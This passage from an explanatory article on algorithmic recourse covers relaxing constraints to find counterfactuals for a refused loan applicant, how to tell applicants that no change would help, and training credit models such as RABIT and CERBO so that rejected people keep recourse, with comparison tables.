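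"Minimal" means no constraint in the set is superfluous. It doesn't mean the set is the smallest possible, as *Why Not?* puts it, or the only one. Suppose that reaching a salary of 45 takes three years and the applicant can wait only one. If the program tests the waiting limit before the salary cap, it discards the waiting limit and reports age, salary and debt. If it tests the salary cap first, it discards the cap and reports age, waiting and debt. Someone who saw only the first conflict might give up the salary cap and still be refused.

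With a decision tree, it is safer to list what blocks each approving leaf:

| Leaf | Blocked by |
| --- | --- |
| A | age rule |
| B | salary cap and waiting limit |
| C | debt limit |

Each row lists every constraint the applicant must give up to make that option available. The applicant can therefore drop either the debt limit alone or both the salary cap and the waiting limit.

### Relaxing only what can give way

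A program that always chose the cheapest repair would drop the age rule and once again advise the applicant to become younger.

*Finding counterfactual explanations through constraint relaxations* (Dev Gupta, Genç and O'Sullivan, 2022) avoids this by dividing the constraints into a fixed background and a set of user requirements that can be relaxed. In a counterfactual search, natural limits, valid categories and one-way rules such as the one for age belong in the background. Personal limits belong with the user requirements, and the system should relax them only with the person's agreement.

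The bank may have added restrictions of its own, such as limiting the search to training instances, to the range of its data or to profiles above some level of plausibility. It makes sense to relax these first, since doing so leaves the applicant's stated limits unchanged. The bank should still tell the applicant if the resulting profile is unusual.

A personal limit often needs to be loosened rather than removed. Dev Gupta and colleagues start with every user requirement at its loosest and tighten them one at a time. They stop tightening a requirement when it reaches the user's original value or when the next step would leave no counterfactual. For the loan applicant, tightening salary first restores the salary cap of 35, but the debt limit stops at 2. Tightening debt first restores the debt limit of 7, but the salary cap stops at 45.

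These two options are at distances of 2.0 and 1.5 from the applicant's present situation. They are equally far from the limits the applicant had already accepted, because $10,000 more salary and $5,000 less debt each add a distance of 1.0. The second measure may be the better guide to what the person would have to reconsider.

The order in which an algorithm tightens requirements implicitly ranks them by priority. In Dev Gupta and colleagues' example, a customer wants a Lenovo laptop with a screen of at least 15 inches, 512 MB of memory and 10 hours of battery life, for no more than $2,000, but none is available. The algorithm tightens brand, screen and memory before battery life, so it recommends accepting 2.2 hours. Had it tightened battery life before screen size, it would have kept 4.5 hours and reduced the screen to 14 inches. The researchers acknowledge that the second laptop may be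 closer to what the customer wanted. A system should therefore show several relaxations, or ask which requirement matters most before it chooses.

### Telling the applicant

If the person keeps their limits, or if no counterfactual exists even without them, the system should report that it has no counterfactual to offer. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (2024) recommends withholding the usual explanation when a person cannot change their prediction, because a list of important features could suggest that changing one of them would help. It recommends notifying developers or regulators instead. If people could get approved only by changing several features together, it recommends warning them not to treat the features as independent.

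A lender can withhold advice in this way, but US law still requires it to give the reasons for a refusal. It can also state how certain it is that no change would work. It needs a proof to say "no change within your limits would lead to approval". After a heuristic search, it can say at most "we did not find a change within your limits".

The loan applicant could receive this message: "With a salary of no more than $35,000 and a debt of at least $7,000, you would not be approved. A salary of $45,000 or a debt of $2,000 would change the decision." If no realistic change would alter the prediction, the message should say so and explain how to contest the decision. Knowing this may save the applicant months of pointless effort and lets them try another lender.

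### Changing the model

Some predictions should be fixed, such as a filter's decision to block malicious content. In lending, however, a fixed refusal can perpetuate itself. Kothari and colleagues note that lenders learn only whether approved borrowers repay, so a person who can never get approval has no way to show that the model was wrong.

The simplest remedy is to choose a different model. The table compares test AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen good borrower above a bad one, with the share of rejected people who have no recourse:

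| Dataset | Model | Test AUC | Without recourse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HELOC | Logistic regression | 0.788 | 22.2% |
| | XGBoost | 0.788 | 22.3% |
| | Random forest | 0.785 | 31.3% |
| German Credit | Logistic regression | 0.760 | 7.4% |
| | XGBoost | 0.761 | 7.1% |
| | Random forest | 0.794 | 28.6% |
| GiveMeSomeCredit | Logistic regression | 0.844 | 15.6% |
| | XGBoost | 0.844 | 16.5% |
| | Random forest | 0.793 | 0.2% |

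On HELOC, replacing the random forest with XGBoost lowers the share of rejected applicants without recourse by nine percentage points and doesn't reduce accuracy. The other two datasets involve a trade-off between accuracy and recourse, and on GiveMeSomeCredit the random forest leaves by far the fewest people without recourse. No type of model is best on every dataset, so a bank has to audit its own candidate models. It should also compare the number of people without recourse, because the percentages are shares of those rejected and a stricter model rejects more people.

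Another option is to remove the features that cause the problem. Cheon and colleagues looked for them in a model trained on data about 29,400 defendants from New York State. Of the defendants predicted to be rearrested, 17.3% would have received the same prediction even with their criminal history cleared. The researchers relaxed one constraint at a time and measured how much more often the prediction changed. Age at release and a record of drug abuse had the largest effects, which suggests that the model relied on these features more than on criminal history.

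A bank can also account for recourse when it trains its model. *Counterfactual Training*, which generates counterfactuals during training, reduced the average cost of a counterfactual with protected features by 18.5% across nine datasets, but the effect varied widely. With age protected, the cost fell by 66% on GiveMeSomeCredit and 44% on housing data, barely changed on Adult and rose by 18% on credit-card data.

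The training method can reduce the changes people need to make, but it does not guarantee that a valid counterfactual exists. With the constraints in force, the search found one in 83% of cases on average, compared with 89% for conventionally trained models. On Adult, the share fell from 99% to 70%. The researchers expect this drop because the method deliberately removes counterfactuals that require small changes but are unrealistic, and they note that a longer search would find more.

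Other methods train the model to leave people with recourse. Kanamori, Kobayashi and Takagi (2025), in *Learning Gradient Boosted Decision Trees with Algorithmic Recourse*, observe that a model trained only for accuracy may leave people with no reasonable action. Their method, RABIT, adds a penalty during training when rejected people have no such action. However, the share of people with recourse can jump as the weight of the penalty changes, so a bank cannot simply set a target such as 70%.

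CERBO, Hossain and colleagues' method, takes the requested share as an input. After adding each tree, it counts the rejected people in the training data for whom it can prove that a change within the set limit exists, then adjusts the penalty accordingly. It uses a separate sample of people to give a statistical guarantee for new applicants. In simulated deployments, CERBO could guarantee recourse to 70% of rejected people in 11 of 12 settings, compared with two for RABIT.

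On the HELOC data, recourse cost little accuracy:

| Training method | Accuracy | Accepted or able to gain acceptance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary boosting | 73.4% | 54.2% |
| RABIT, tuned | 72.7% | 90.0% |
| CERBO | 72.8% | 99.2% |

These figures are meaningful only if the measure of effort is sound. CERBO reached 99.9% on Adult, but Hossain and colleagues do not count this result, because the measure they had adopted from RABIT treated small increases in capital gains, such as from $0 to $1, as almost no effort. If one extra dollar can change a model's decision, people technically have recourse, but they can also easily game the model. A bank that trains a model to provide recourse therefore needs to check which changes lead to a favourable decision.
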